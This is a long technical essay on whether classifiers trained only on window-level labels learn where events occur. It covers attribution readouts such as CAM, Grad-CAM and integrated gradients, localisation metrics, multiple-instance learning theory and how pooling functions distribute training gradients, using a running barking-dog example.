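# Whether a classifier trained on window-level labels learns where an event is, and how to test it without position labels

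## The question, the readouts and the measures

Suppose a dog barks once in a ten-second audio clip, from 6.0 to 6.8 seconds, and an annotator labels the clip "dog" without recording the time. A neural network trained on thousands of clips labelled this way learns to give high "dog" scores to new clips that contain barking and low scores to clips that do not. Its internal values may also encode when each bark happens, even though no label included a time. If they do, it may be possible to extract those times and use the network as a detector that gives times as well as labels.

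This way of training is called weak supervision, and it appeals mostly because it requires less labelling work. Marking the start and end of every sound, or drawing a box round every object in a photograph, is slow, whereas uploaded videos already have titles and tags that can serve as labels, as Kumar and Raj (2016) pointed out in *Audio Event Detection using Weakly Labeled Data*. The same question comes up with images, sensor data and text, so the terms used here are general. A *window* is one input to the classifier, such as the ten-second clip or a photograph. A *frame* is one position inside it, such as a time step or a patch of the image. The annotator's "dog" is a *window-level label*; start and end times, or a box, would be a *position label*. The usual formal setting is multiple-instance learning, in which a window counts as positive if at least one of its frames does.

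### Three separate claims

Saying that such a classifier "learns where the bark is" could mean any of three things. The response claim is that the classifier's score depends on the bark itself, not on something that tends to accompany barking. The preservation claim is that some layer inside the network preserves the bark's position, so that the bark makes the values for the frames between 6.0 and 6.8 seconds differ from the others. The third claim involves a *readout*, which is any procedure that takes the trained network and the clip and returns a score for each frame, whether or not the scores are accurate. The recovery claim is that some readout gives high scores during the bark and low scores elsewhere.

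A correct "dog" label for the clip establishes none of these. If most of the dog clips in the training set came from parks, a classifier could label clips correctly from birdsong without using the bark. A cue of this kind is a *shortcut*. Studies of photographs provide possible examples. Oquab, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Is object localization for free?*, found that their network recognised some objects in everyday scenes well but located them badly, including baseball bats and gloves. They attributed this to context, since a baseball field is strong evidence for a bat. A bat is also a small target, so the low location score does not by itself prove that the network relied on the field. Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, show a map for "sink" that peaks on the faucet and one for "skis" that peaks on the ski poles. They attribute this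 to how often the two objects in each pair appear together.

Preservation can fail even when the classifier responds to the bark. For example, a network might add up the sound energy in the frequency band of barking over the whole clip. The total is the same whether the dog barks at 1 second or at 6, so the label is correct but the total contains no information about time. The individual energies still contain that information. A claim about preservation must therefore specify a layer, because the raw waveform trivially contains the position and the final score normally contains none of it. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, attributed the loss of position information in image networks to the fully connected layers, which mix values from all positions.

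Recovery depends on the readout as much as on the network. Dumpis and Virtanen (2026), in *Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier*, trained two classifiers on clip labels alone, using the same frozen feature layers. One scored every frame and took the maximum. The other combined the features over time before classifying, so they reconstructed times afterwards with integrated gradients (defined below). The highest-scoring frame lay inside the event in 97.3% of cases with the frame scores and in 82.6% with integrated gradients. A good presence score also doesn't guarantee good localisation; for example, speech was the class their clip-level classifier recognised best, but it was among the worst located.

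This gives two standards for judging a readout. *Localisation accuracy* is how well the readout matches where the event is, and *faithfulness* is how well it matches what the classifier responds to. Suppose a classifier for barking responds to the rattle of the dog's collar instead. If the collar rattles from 2 to 4 seconds in a clip and the dog barks at another time, a perfectly faithful readout marks the rattle and misses the bark. If the rattle and the bark coincide, the same readout gets a perfect localisation score, even though the classifier doesn't use the bark. An unfaithful readout can also score well on localisation. For example, one that marked the loudest part of every clip would often land on the bark, whatever the classifier responded to.

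Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, met this problem when evaluating their own method. They thought it unsafe to score a map by how much of it falls inside a hand-drawn box, because the surroundings may contribute to the prediction. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, their map also highlighted the leaf. They reported that they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a faulty model from a faulty readout. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, scored localisation and faithfulness in separate experiments.

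### The readouts

Let h(t) be the list of feature values the network computes at frame t, hₖ(t) the k-th of them, T the number of frames and S the window's score for "dog". At some point between h and S, the network combines values from all frames into one value for the window, a step called *pooling*. In images, two spatial coordinates replace t.

**Frame scores before pooling.** Some networks compute a score for every frame and pool the scores, for instance by taking the largest:

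s(t) = g(h(t)),  S = pool(s(1), …, s(T))

The readout is s(t). Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, call this the instance-level approach and contrast it with embedding-level networks, which pool the features before classifying. Embedding-level networks have no frame scores, but earlier work cited by Ilse et al. found them better at classifying the window. Ilse et al. also cite evidence that the frame scores of instance-level methods were often inaccurate.

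**Class activation mapping (CAM).** Zhou and colleagues considered networks that sum each feature over all positions and then take a weighted sum of the totals. Changing the order of the two sums gives the map:

S = Σₖ wₖ Σₜ hₖ(t) = Σₜ Σₖ wₖ hₖ(t),  M(t) = Σₖ wₖ hₖ(t)

The values M(t) sum exactly to S, apart from a constant bias term, so M(t) is the part of the score that comes through frame t. The frame's features may depend on a wide stretch of the input, and the map does not show which part of that stretch mattered.

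**Grad-CAM.** CAM works only on networks with that particular ending. Selvaraju and colleagues replaced the weights wₖ with averaged gradients, which any differentiable network can provide:

βₖ = (1/T) Σₜ ∂S/∂hₖ(t),  L(t) = max(0, Σₖ βₖ hₖ(t))

On a network of the CAM type, βₖ equals wₖ up to a constant factor, and the map is the CAM map with its negative values set to zero. On other networks, the averaging gives each feature one weight for the entire clip, even if later layers treat early and late frames differently.

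**Attention weights.** Ilse and colleagues pool with a weighted average whose weights come from a small trained network with parameters u and V:

a(t) = exp(uᵀ tanh(V h(t))) / Σⱼ exp(uᵀ tanh(V h(j))),  z = Σₜ a(t) h(t)

Later layers compute S from z, and the readout is the weight a(t). The weights are described only as a proxy for frame scores. A frame's weight sets how much of h(t) enters the average, but the later layers determine whether that content raises or lowers the score. A frame can therefore have a large weight and lower the score for "dog". The weights also sum to 1 in every clip, including clips without a dog.

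**Gradients.** Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated the network near a given input by a linear function and used the size of its coefficients. Carried over to a spectrogram, which has several input values x at each frame, their rule of taking the largest gives

G(t) = max |∂S/∂x|, over the inputs x at frame t

The gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, so it can be zero even when the input matters a great deal. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat from there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although reducing x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

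**Integrated gradients.** Their remedy is to add up gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image or silence, to the actual input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output and i picks out one input value. In the example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the result is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the output. In general, the values sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Completeness holds whether the classifier responded to the bark or to the collar, so it doesn't show which one it used. To get a score per frame, Dumpis and Virtanen averaged the absolute values over each tenth of a second. Taking absolute values merges evidence for the class with evidence against it.

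**Occlusion.** One can also blank out a stretch of the input around frame t and record the drop in the score:

O(t) = S(x) − S(x with the frames around t blanked out)

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs to test whether a classifier was using the object or its surroundings. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if the dog's ball stayed visible, the top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the class score was most sensitive to the wheel. Preservation and response can therefore differ, because a layer can hold the position of something that contributes little to the output. With occlusion, as with scores based on deleting parts of the input,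 the class score may drop only because the altered picture may resemble nothing in the training data.

CAM, Grad-CAM, gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion are *attributions*, readouts computed after training to estimate how much each frame contributed to the output. Frame scores and attention weights are values that the network produces while computing its output.

### The measures

Now suppose someone does have the true times of the bark and wants to score a readout. With the 0.1-second frames that Dumpis and Virtanen use, the clip has 100 frames, 8 of them in the bark. Say the readout peaks at 6.4 seconds, and a threshold on its scores marks the stretch from 6.3 to 7.3 seconds. The marked stretch starts after the bark begins and runs past its end, perhaps because of an echo. Of the 10 marked frames, 5 lie inside the bark.

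Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of frames in both the marked and true stretches divided by the number in either. The two stretches share 5 frames and together cover 13, from 6.0 to 7.3 seconds, so IoU is 5/13, about 0.38.

Frame-level F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of marked frames that are true (5/10), and recall, the share of true frames that are marked (5/8). Here it is 2 × 0.5 × 0.625 / (0.5 + 0.625), or about 0.56. For a single clip, F1 always equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it adds no information beyond IoU, and an F1 of 0.56 in one paper may describe the same performance as an IoU of 0.38 in another.

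In the pointing game, which Zhang and colleagues introduced for images, only the highest-scoring position counts. The peak at 6.4 seconds is inside the bark, so this clip is a hit. Accuracy over many clips is hits divided by hits plus misses. Zhang and colleagues intended the game not to measure the event's extent. They also intended it not to measure the classifier's own accuracy, since the experimenter specifies which class to locate. A readout that marked only the frame at 6.4 seconds would score a hit, with an IoU of 1/8.

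The area under the precision-recall curve, or average precision, needs no threshold. To compute it, we rank the 100 frames by score and average the precisions measured at each bark frame, counting only the frames ranked up to that point. If the readout ranks the five bark frames after 6.3 seconds first, then the five frames that follow the bark, then the three bark frames it had missed, the precisions are 1 for the first five bark frames and 6/11, 7/12 and 8/13 for the others. Their average is 0.84. A random ranking would average about 0.12.

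The IoU of 0.38 and the average precision of 0.84 come from the same scores. Much of the difference is due to the threshold. A stricter one that marked only the top five frames would have given an IoU of 5/8. Conventions for setting the threshold vary. Zhou and colleagues cut at 20% of the map's maximum and Selvaraju and colleagues at 15%. Dumpis and Virtanen chose a percentile using validation clips with position labels, which most users of weak labels don't have. Their best value for integrated gradients was the 56th percentile. Applied within one clip, that marks 44 frames out of 100, so the IoU for a bark of 8 frames can't exceed 8/44, or 0.18, even if the ranking is perfect.

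The choice of threshold can change a conclusion. In their main comparison, integrated gradients reach a mean IoU of 0.39, close to the 0.42 of the weakly trained frame scores. In their sweep over thresholds, however, the frame scores peak at 0.54 and integrated gradients at 0.39. The threshold therefore seems to explain at least part of why the two methods look close in the main comparison.

### Early findings in images and sound

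Simonyan and colleagues used gradient maps in the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, a contest in recognising 1,000 classes of object in photographs. They added a colour-based segmentation step because a map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object. Entrants could make five guesses per image, and a guess counted only if both the class and the box around the object were right. The gradient-map entry, whose network was trained without boxes, failed on 46.4% of the test images, and the winner failed on 29.9%.

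Two years later, Oquab and colleagues made location the main question. Their network scored many overlapping patches of an image and passed on only the highest score, so each training step adjusted the network based on one patch. They conceded that there was "no guarantee" that this patch contained the object. But they argued that wrong patches differ from image to image, so their effects should largely cancel, while the object recurs. This argument does not rule out the network learning a shortcut that recurs as reliably as the object.

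They took the network's best point for each class in each image, counted it as correct if it fell within 18 pixels of a true box, and ranked the points by confidence. The resulting average precision therefore mixes recognition with location, and it is not comparable with the frame-level figure for the bark. It was 74.5% on Pascal VOC 2012, a standard set of photographs with 20 classes, and 41.2% on the more cluttered COCO set. Always choosing the centre of the image, with the same confidences, gave about 51% on Pascal VOC and 19% on COCO. R-CNN, a detector trained on boxes, reached 74.8% on Pascal VOC. These results are good evidence that the network learned approximate position, but it did much worse on extent. When they required boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5, mean average precision dropped to 11.7%, which they attributed partly to the network's focus on distinctive parts such as an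 aeroplane's propeller.

With CAM, Zhou and colleagues brought the ImageNet localisation error down to 37.1%, against 34.2% for AlexNet, an older network trained with boxes. This comparison makes CAM look somewhat better than it was, because the 37.1% relied on a hand-tuned rule for proposing several boxes per image. Without that rule the error was 42.9%, and GoogLeNet, the architecture they built on, reached 26.7% when trained with boxes. In *Weakly Supervised Localization using Deep Feature Maps*, Bency, Kwon and colleagues (2016) went from points to boxes by searching for the region that scored highest for a class. They noted that training photographs usually have the object in the middle, and that class scores rise as an object nears the centre.

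Early results on sound were weaker. Kumar and Raj took 457 video soundtracks, about 22 hours in all, with ten kinds of event such as clapping, hammering and laughing. They cut the recordings into one-second segments and trained a support vector machine and a small neural network on recording-level labels, keeping the position labels for scoring. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen segment with the event outranks one without it; guessing gives 0.5. The two methods averaged 0.658 and 0.650 for locating events, and about 0.70 for recognising whole recordings. These were the best values across several feature settings, and both methods stayed below 0.6 for hammering and laughing. The scores therefore contained some temporal information, but not much, and one-second segments are too coarse to time a 0.8-second bark.

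Within a year, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2017), in *Attention and Localization based on a Deep Convolutional Recurrent Model*, added an attention module and a localisation module to a network trained on four-second clips from homes. Their error rate for labelling clips fell from 0.13 to 0.11. For location, they showed a single clip, with child speech and two percussive sounds, and compared the network's output with rough times they had marked by hand.

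## What presence labels can and cannot determine about position

The early networks located events using labels without positions. Better networks can improve on those results, but only up to a limit. Some sets of windows and labels are consistent with several possible event positions, and no classifier can determine from the labels alone which is correct.

### The labelling rule

Let yₜ be 1 if frame t contains the event and 0 if it does not, and let Y be the window's label. The multiple-instance assumption is

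Y = y₁ OR y₂ OR … OR y_T = max yₜ

so a window is negative only if every one of its frames is. The two possible labels differ greatly in how much they reveal. A ten-second clip with 100 frames allows 2¹⁰⁰ ways of marking each frame as bark or not bark. The label "no dog" leaves exactly one of these, the one with no bark anywhere. The label "dog" excludes only that one and leaves all the others. The only frame labels that anyone knows in this setting are therefore negative ones, as *Rethinking Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) points out.

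A classifier can learn what a bark is from clip-level labels by elimination. If birdsong occurs in clips labelled "dog" and also in clips labelled "no dog", then birdsong is not barking. After enough negative clips, barking may be the only sound in the positive clips that has never occurred in a negative one. This works only if the same sound has the same label wherever it occurs, and if every non-event sound eventually occurs in a negative clip.

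Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, show how elimination can fail. Suppose the task is to learn "spoon" from labelled images in which spoons and forks always appear together. The labels then fit "fork" as well as "spoon". A single negative image containing a fork would rule out "fork". Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, give a more extreme case, in which every window contains both an event frame and a non-event frame. Every label is then positive, so the labels contain no information about which frames contain the event.

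### What the theorems guarantee

Theorists usually state such results using the PAC ("probably approximately correct") criterion. A learning method meets it if, for any error level chosen in advance, the method is very likely to return a classifier with error below that level, given a reasonable number of examples. "Error" can mean wrong labels for frames or for windows, and it matters a great deal which one a theorem bounds.

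Blum and Kalai gave an early general result for frames in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* (1998), assuming that all frames are independent draws from a single distribution. Suppose each frame is given the label of its window and treated as a separate training example. Event frames always receive the right label, but a non-event frame receives the wrong one whenever any of the other T − 1 frames in its window contains the event. If a share p of all frames are non-event frames, a non-event frame is labelled correctly with probability p^(T−1), whether it contains birdsong, traffic or silence. This is ordinary learning with noisy labels, where the noise affects only one class and has a constant rate. Methods for that problem exist for many families of classifiers, and their guarantees apply to the labels of individual frames.

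Non-event frames are mislabeled more often in longer windows. With p = 0.99, a non-event frame gets the right label 91% of the time in windows of 10 frames, but only 37% of the time in windows of 100. With p = 0.95 and 100 frames, the figure is 0.6%, and there are hardly any negative windows to learn from. These figures assume that frames are independent, which is unrealistic for most data. A clip recorded in a park has park sounds throughout, and a bark lasts several frames.

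Sabato and Tishby allowed any distribution over windows, without assuming independence, and any rule for combining frame labels that the learner knows. Their bound depends on the VC dimension d of the frame classifiers, which is the largest number of frames that the family can label in every possible way. If two window classifiers disagree on a set of m windows, their frame classifiers must disagree on some of the mT frames inside. So the family can label the m windows in at most as many ways as it can label the mT frames, and that number is at most about (emT/d)^d. Labelling the windows in all 2^m ways requires 2^m ≤ (emT/d)^d, which limits m to roughly d log T. The number of training windows needed therefore grows only logarithmically with window length.

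That result is encouraging for recognising events in long recordings, but it guarantees accuracy only on window labels. Sabato and Tishby acknowledge this limit, and they use their all-positive example to show that no general guarantee for frames is possible. *Weak to Strong Learning from Aggregate Labels* (2024) also summarises their result as a bound on window error. The same limit applies to Goel and Klivans's *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time* (2017), which gives an efficient algorithm for labelling future windows even when the frames within a window have different distributions.

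Doran and Ray recovered a guarantee for frames under a weaker assumption than independence. Let c(x) be the probability that a frame x comes from a positive window. For event frames c(x) = 1, because they never occur in negative windows. For non-event frames, Doran and Ray require some γ > 0 such that

c(x) ≤ 1 − γ

In other words, every kind of non-event frame must come from a negative window at least a fraction γ of the time. The frames in a window may otherwise depend on each other. To get the frame error below ε with probability 1 − δ, it is then enough to have a number of examples of order

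(1/εγ) × (d log(1/εγ) + log(1/δ))

When the fork never appears without a spoon, γ = 0 and the bound becomes infinite. Doran and Ray also find that earlier proofs that multiple-instance learning is computationally hard rely on cases where γ = 0.

The method behind this theorem is to choose, among the classifiers that reject every frame from the negative windows, the one that rejects the fewest frames from the positive windows. For some families of classifiers, finding it is computationally intractable. Ranking the frames is easier. Since c(x) is 1 for event frames and at most 1 − γ for the rest, c ranks every event frame above every other frame. An ordinary classifier trained to predict the window's label from a single frame approximates c, so it should rank frames well too. To turn the ranking into a map, the user needs a threshold between 1 − γ and 1, but normally doesn't know γ.

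If a bark fills 8 of a clip's 100 frames and half the clips contain a bark, 4% of all frames are bark frames, so a classifier that never marks anything has a frame error of only 4%. The theorem's bound on frame error is therefore weak evidence about position unless ε is well below 4%. The theorem allows for clips tagged "dog" that contain no bark, but not for clips labelled "no dog" that contain one.

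Doran and Ray tested the ranking prediction on 45 datasets whose frame labels they used only for scoring: 12 of images, 20 of newsgroup text and 13 of birdsong. They gave each frame its window's label and trained a standard support vector machine on those labels. On average, it ranked frames better than four methods designed for multiple-instance data. This is indirect evidence that γ is usually above zero in data of this kind. But the simple method failed badly on some datasets. On one of the newsgroup sets, its area under the ROC curve was 0.454, slightly worse than guessing, while one of the specialised methods reached 0.940.

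Most neural networks minimise the error on windows rather than on individual frames, and the theory for that procedure is much weaker. Doran and Ray prove that if a window classifier takes the maximum over its frame labels, its error is at most T times the frame error. Accurate frame labels therefore give accurate window labels, at least in short windows. Doran and Ray don't prove the converse, and they remark that a frame classifier trained to minimise window error may not label frames successfully. *Rethinking Multiple Instance Learning* gives a plausible reason. Recognising one easy event frame per window is enough to label the windows correctly, which leaves no error for training to correct. For the bark, the easy frame might be its loudest tenth of a second.

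Peng and Zhang (2019), in *Address Instance-level Label Prediction in Multiple Instance Learning*, tried to avoid this by training on an estimate of the frame error. Write π for the share of non-event frames, and L(f(x), 1) and L(f(x), 0) for the loss on frame x if its true label is event or non-event. Their estimate is

R = E_all[L(f(x), 1)] + π × E_neg[L(f(x), 0) − L(f(x), 1)]

where E_all averages over all frames and E_neg over frames from negative windows. The formula starts by counting every frame as an event and then uses the negative windows to correct for the ones that aren't. It is unbiased if frames are independent, π is known, and non-event frames have the same distribution in both kinds of window. That last condition fails if dog clips come mostly from parks. The formula would then count the surplus birdsong in the positive clips as part of the event.

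### Context that predicts the label better than part of the event

Even birdsong that does occur in some negative clips can cause trouble, because it may predict the label better than part of the bark does. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, made this argument for images. They treat each patch of an image as one of a fixed set of cues, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet or water. They then suppose, generously, that the learner knows exactly how well each cue predicts the image's label. CAM approximates this probability at each position and marks the positions where it exceeds a threshold. Their lemma is that some threshold gives a perfect map if and only if

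p(Y = 1 | foreground cue) ≥ p(Y = 1 | background cue)

for every pairing of a foreground cue with a background cue. If water predicts "duck" better than feet do, any threshold that keeps the feet also keeps the water. On this basis they call localisation from presence labels ill-posed.

A hypothetical dataset has 1,000 clips labelled "dog" and 1,000 labelled "no dog". Birdsong occurs in 90% of the positive clips and 10% of the negative ones, so a clip with birdsong is labelled "dog" with probability 900/1,000, or 0.90. The bark's faint onset is audible in 60% of the positive clips, and in 20% of the negative clips another faint noise sounds just like it, so the probability for the onset is 600/800, or 0.75. The loud part of the bark never occurs in a negative clip, so its probability is 1. Any threshold on this probability that keeps the onset also keeps the birdsong.

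Suppose that in one clip the bark runs from 6.0 to 6.8 seconds, its first two frames are the faint onset, and birdsong fills 30 other frames. A threshold of 0.95 marks the six loud frames of the bark, for an IoU of 6/8, or 0.75. A threshold of 0.80 adds the birdsong, and the IoU falls to 6/38, or 0.16. A threshold of 0.70 also adds the two onset frames, for an IoU of 8/38, or 0.21. The highest-scoring frame is inside the bark, so the readout would score a hit in the pointing game every time, but no threshold marks the bark's exact extent. This resembles what Oquab and colleagues found in photographs.

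Changing the proportion of positive clips would not help, because the order of the two probabilities depends only on how much more common each sound is in positive clips than in negative ones. Birdsong is nine times as common, and the onset is three times as common. Choe and colleagues suggest changing what the added windows contain. One option is to add more negative windows with the misleading context. With 300 extra "no dog" clips that have birdsong but no onset-like noise, the probability of "dog" given birdsong falls to 900/1,300, or 0.69. The probability given the onset stays at 0.75, so a threshold of 0.72 separates the two.

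The other option is to add positive windows that contain the neglected part of the event. In this example, that takes over 1,200 extra clips with an audible onset and no birdsong. If the extra clips had birdsong at the usual rate of 90%, birdsong would still predict the label better than the onset, however many clips were added. Adding negative windows instead takes far fewer clips. Choe and colleagues suspect that a shortage of negatives also explains poor localisation on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. Every picture contains a bird, so the classifier may attend only to certain parts of it.

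The argument is narrower than the word "ill-posed" suggests. Under a strict OR rule, no frame of the event can occur in a negative window, so an onset that sounded like nothing else would predict "dog" with probability 1, and no context could predict it better. The lemma's condition fails only if part of the event resembles something else, as a duck's feet resemble a goose's, or if some labels are wrong. Choe and colleagues illustrate the problem with duck photographs that show more lake than feet, but the larger area of lake would not cause the failure by itself, because feet that appeared only in duck photographs would still predict "duck" perfectly.

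Their conclusion that no method can succeed when the condition fails holds only for methods that score each patch by its own content. A frame score that also uses the following half second of audio could distinguish the onset of a bark from a similar noise with no bark after it.

### Jang and Kwon's conditions on the network

Drawing on neighbouring frames in this way is something that Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, advise against. They assume that a network can learn to label windows, and ask when it can also learn to label frames. Their theory has two main conditions:

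- The lowest achievable window error must equal the sum of the lowest achievable frame errors. If the frames in a window depend on each other, it must equal a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1.
- Predictions for a frame must not use anything from outside that frame, unless a function of the frame alone could have produced the same predictions.

They apply these conditions to five ways of pooling. In the table, h(t) is the features of frame t, g is a classifier and a(t) is an attention weight. "Yes" means they call the network learnable for frames. The last column gives the area under the ROC curve they measured for windows and for frames.

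| Pooling | Window score | Independent frames | Frames in general | AUROC, windows / frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | pool of g(h(t)) | yes | no | not compared |
| Embedding | g(pool of h(t)) | no | no | not compared |
| Attention | g(Σ a(t) h(t)) | no | no | 0.95 / 0.73 |
| Additive | Σ g(a(t) h(t)) | no | no | 0.92 / 0.81 |
| Conjunctive | Σ a(t) g(h(t)) | yes | yes | 0.95 / 0.95 |

Only conjunctive pooling, which classifies each frame and then takes a weighted sum of the outputs, passes in general. Jang and Kwon also offer their conclusions about instance and embedding pooling as an explanation for the results of earlier tests by Raff and Holt.

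The measurements, made on windows of ten handwritten digits, are more persuasive than the theory. Networks with nearly the same accuracy on windows differed widely on frames. TransMIL, an attention network based on the transformer, scored 0.96 on windows but only 0.54 on frames, which is barely better than guessing. This is good evidence that window accuracy predicts frame accuracy poorly, at least on this artificial task.

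Jang and Kwon's theorems on position information are the most strongly worded. They state that a network is "unable to learn from instances" if its frame features come from a recurrent layer, which reads frames in order and carries information from one to the next. The same applies to a network with positional encodings, which add values to a frame's features to mark its place in the window, unless the frame alone could have yielded the same predictions. Under the theorems, position information may enter the attention weights but not the frame predictions.

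They tested this on synthetic web-traffic data with conjunctive pooling, and used NDCG to score how well each network ranked the time steps, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Without position information, the score was 0.676. Adding positional encodings to the features throughout lowered it to 0.665, and adding recurrent features lowered it to 0.620. When only the attention weights used them, the score rose to 0.727 with positional encodings and 0.714 with recurrent features. The worst result, 0.523, came from using recurrent features only for the frame predictions. These results support the practical advice about where position information should enter, but a network that drops from 0.676 to 0.665 can clearly still learn.

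The definitions don't support the strong wording either. Jang and Kwon pair each frame with its *window's* label and measure frame error against that label. By this standard, a classifier that marks the birdsong in a dog clip as "dog" makes no error. In Sabato and Tishby's all-positive example, a classifier that marks every frame would have zero error and so count as having learned the frames, although it contains no information about position.

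The condition on errors also fails in a simple case, where each window has two independent frames and each frame contains the event with probability 1/2. The two frames together determine the window's label, so the lowest window error is 0. If we predict the label from only one frame, we are always right when that frame contains the event. When it doesn't, the label depends on the other frame, and any guess is wrong half the time. The lowest error is therefore 1/4 for each frame, and the sum is 1/2 rather than 0. Yet one of the theorems states that instance pooling satisfies the condition whenever frames are independent. Its proof switches from the window's label to separate frame labels partway through, without deriving one from the other.

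The negative verdicts are weak for a different reason, because they rest on a network's ability to use information from outside the frame. A network with that ability can still learn to ignore the other frames, so the verdicts show at most that it is not guaranteed to learn the frames. The positive verdict on conjunctive pooling also does not mean that such a network will find the event in every dataset, since no pooling method can tell the spoon from the fork. *LadderMIL* (2025) restates the condition about outside information in an appendix on proving frame-level learnability, but even in Jang and Kwon's own lemma that condition is only necessary, so a network could meet it and still fail to learn the frames.

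### Cases that the labels cannot settle

Some ambiguities remain whatever network is used, and only different data can remove them. The clearest case is context that always accompanies the event, such as a dog's collar that rattles whenever the dog barks. Extra positive windows don't resolve this ambiguity, even if some contain a bark without a rattle. Those windows rule out "rattle" as the whole answer, but "bark or rattle" still fits every label. The training set needs negative windows that contain the context, in this case clips of a rattling collar and a silent dog, labelled "no bark".

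If the event occurs in every window, there are no negative windows, and the remedy is to collect some. If the event instead fills each positive window from end to end, every frame has the same label as its window. In Doran and Ray's framework this is ordinary supervised learning, and the task is easy for a classifier that looks at single frames. But no training window contains the start or end of the event. A network that classifies the window only as a whole fits the labels as well as one that classifies each frame, and the labels do not determine what either network should output at a boundary. Cutting the recordings into shorter windows around the event's start and end, and labelling each one afresh, would supply the missing information about boundaries.

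A label may also depend on something's absence. In Jang and Kwon's digit task, one class consists of windows that contain a 1 but no 7. The 1 has a position, but the absence of a 7 is a fact about the whole window, so no frame is the right place to mark it. Elimination fails here too, because a 1 also occurs in windows that contain a 7, which are outside the class. A learner that applied the OR rule would therefore discard the 1 as irrelevant. The OR rule would hold again if 1 and 7 had separate presence labels.

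The same remedy works when the label depends on a combination. Another of Jang and Kwon's classes requires both a 3 and a 5. Neither digit is the event by itself, and if the digits are drawn uniformly, a window of ten that has a 3 in a given place also contains a 5 about 61% of the time. Scoring frames individually can show that 3s and 5s are both associated with the label, but not that the label requires both. *Learning from Majority Label* (2025) studies windows labelled by their most common class. Under that rule, a short event can be present without affecting the label, and each class would need its own presence label for such an event to affect the labels. Sabato and Tishby's bounds cover rules like these if the learner is given the rule, but again only for window labels.

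The faint onset is harder to deal with. Extra negative clips can push birdsong below the onset in the ranking, but they can't make the onset sound different from noises that resemble it. If the surrounding frames don't distinguish the onset from those noises either, presence labels cannot determine where the bark begins, and someone has to mark the start in at least a few clips.

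## How pooling and network structure carry position to the output

Even when the labels determine where an event is, a network may fail to learn the position. During training, the error signal starts from the window's score, and the pooling step controls how much of it reaches each frame. The layers before pooling matter too, because they can move information between frames.

### Which frames the training signal reaches

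Write sₜ for the score of frame t, a number between 0 and 1, S for the window's score and Y for its label. The usual loss is the cross-entropy:

loss = −Y log S − (1 − Y) log(1 − S)

The gradient for frame t is ∂loss/∂S × ∂S/∂sₜ. The first factor is the same for every frame in a window. It is −1/S if the window is positive and 1/(1 − S) if it is negative. Training on a positive window therefore raises the scores of frames for which ∂S/∂sₜ is positive and lowers the scores of those for which it is negative. Training on a negative window does the reverse. Wang, Li and Metze (2018) derived the second factor for five kinds of pooling in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*. The last two columns apply their formulas to a window of three frames with scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1.

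| Pooling | S | ∂S/∂sₜ | S in the example | Derivatives in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | max sₜ | 1 for the top frame, 0 for the rest | 0.90 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Mean | Σ sₜ / T | 1/T | 0.53 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Linear softmax | Σ sₜ² / Σ sₜ | (2sₜ − S) / Σ sⱼ | 0.74 | 0.66, 0.29, −0.34 |
| Exponential softmax | Σ sₜ exp(sₜ) / Σ exp(sₜ) | (1 − S + sₜ) exp(sₜ) / Σ exp(sⱼ) | 0.63 | 0.58, 0.33, 0.10 |
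| Attention, equal weights | Σ aₜ sₜ / Σ aₜ | aₜ / Σ aⱼ | 0.53 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

For linear softmax, the quotient rule gives the derivative (2sₜ Σ sⱼ − Σ sⱼ²) / (Σ sⱼ)², which simplifies to the expression in the table. It changes sign at sₜ = S/2, here 0.37. If the clip contains a bark, training pushes the frames scored 0.9 and 0.6 up and the frame scored 0.1 down. Max pooling gives the 0.6 frame no gradient, although it may belong to the same bark. Its score can still rise indirectly, because all frames share the network's weights and a change that raises the top frame also raises frames that sound like it. Mean pooling pushes all three frames up equally, even if the third is silent. Exponential softmax also pushes all three up, but the third only slightly.

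Suppose a bark fills 8 of 100 frames and the network scores every frame perfectly, with 1 during the bark and 0 elsewhere. Max pooling and linear softmax both give S = 1, so the loss is zero. Mean pooling gives 0.08 and exponential softmax gives 0.19, so the loss is large even though the frame scores are perfect, and training will raise the scores of frames outside the bark to reduce it.

Linear softmax raises or lowers a frame's score depending on whether it is above or below half the window score, S/2. This threshold depends on the network's current scores, not on where the bark is. If the frame at 0.6 is birdsong and the frame at 0.1 is the bark's faint onset, training on a positive window raises the birdsong frame's score and lowers the onset frame's. Only negative windows containing birdsong can correct the network's response to birdsong. In a negative window, linear softmax pushes every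 frame's score towards S/2, so the score of 0.1 rises at first. Wang and colleagues argue that all scores eventually shrink to zero because S/2 is always below S.

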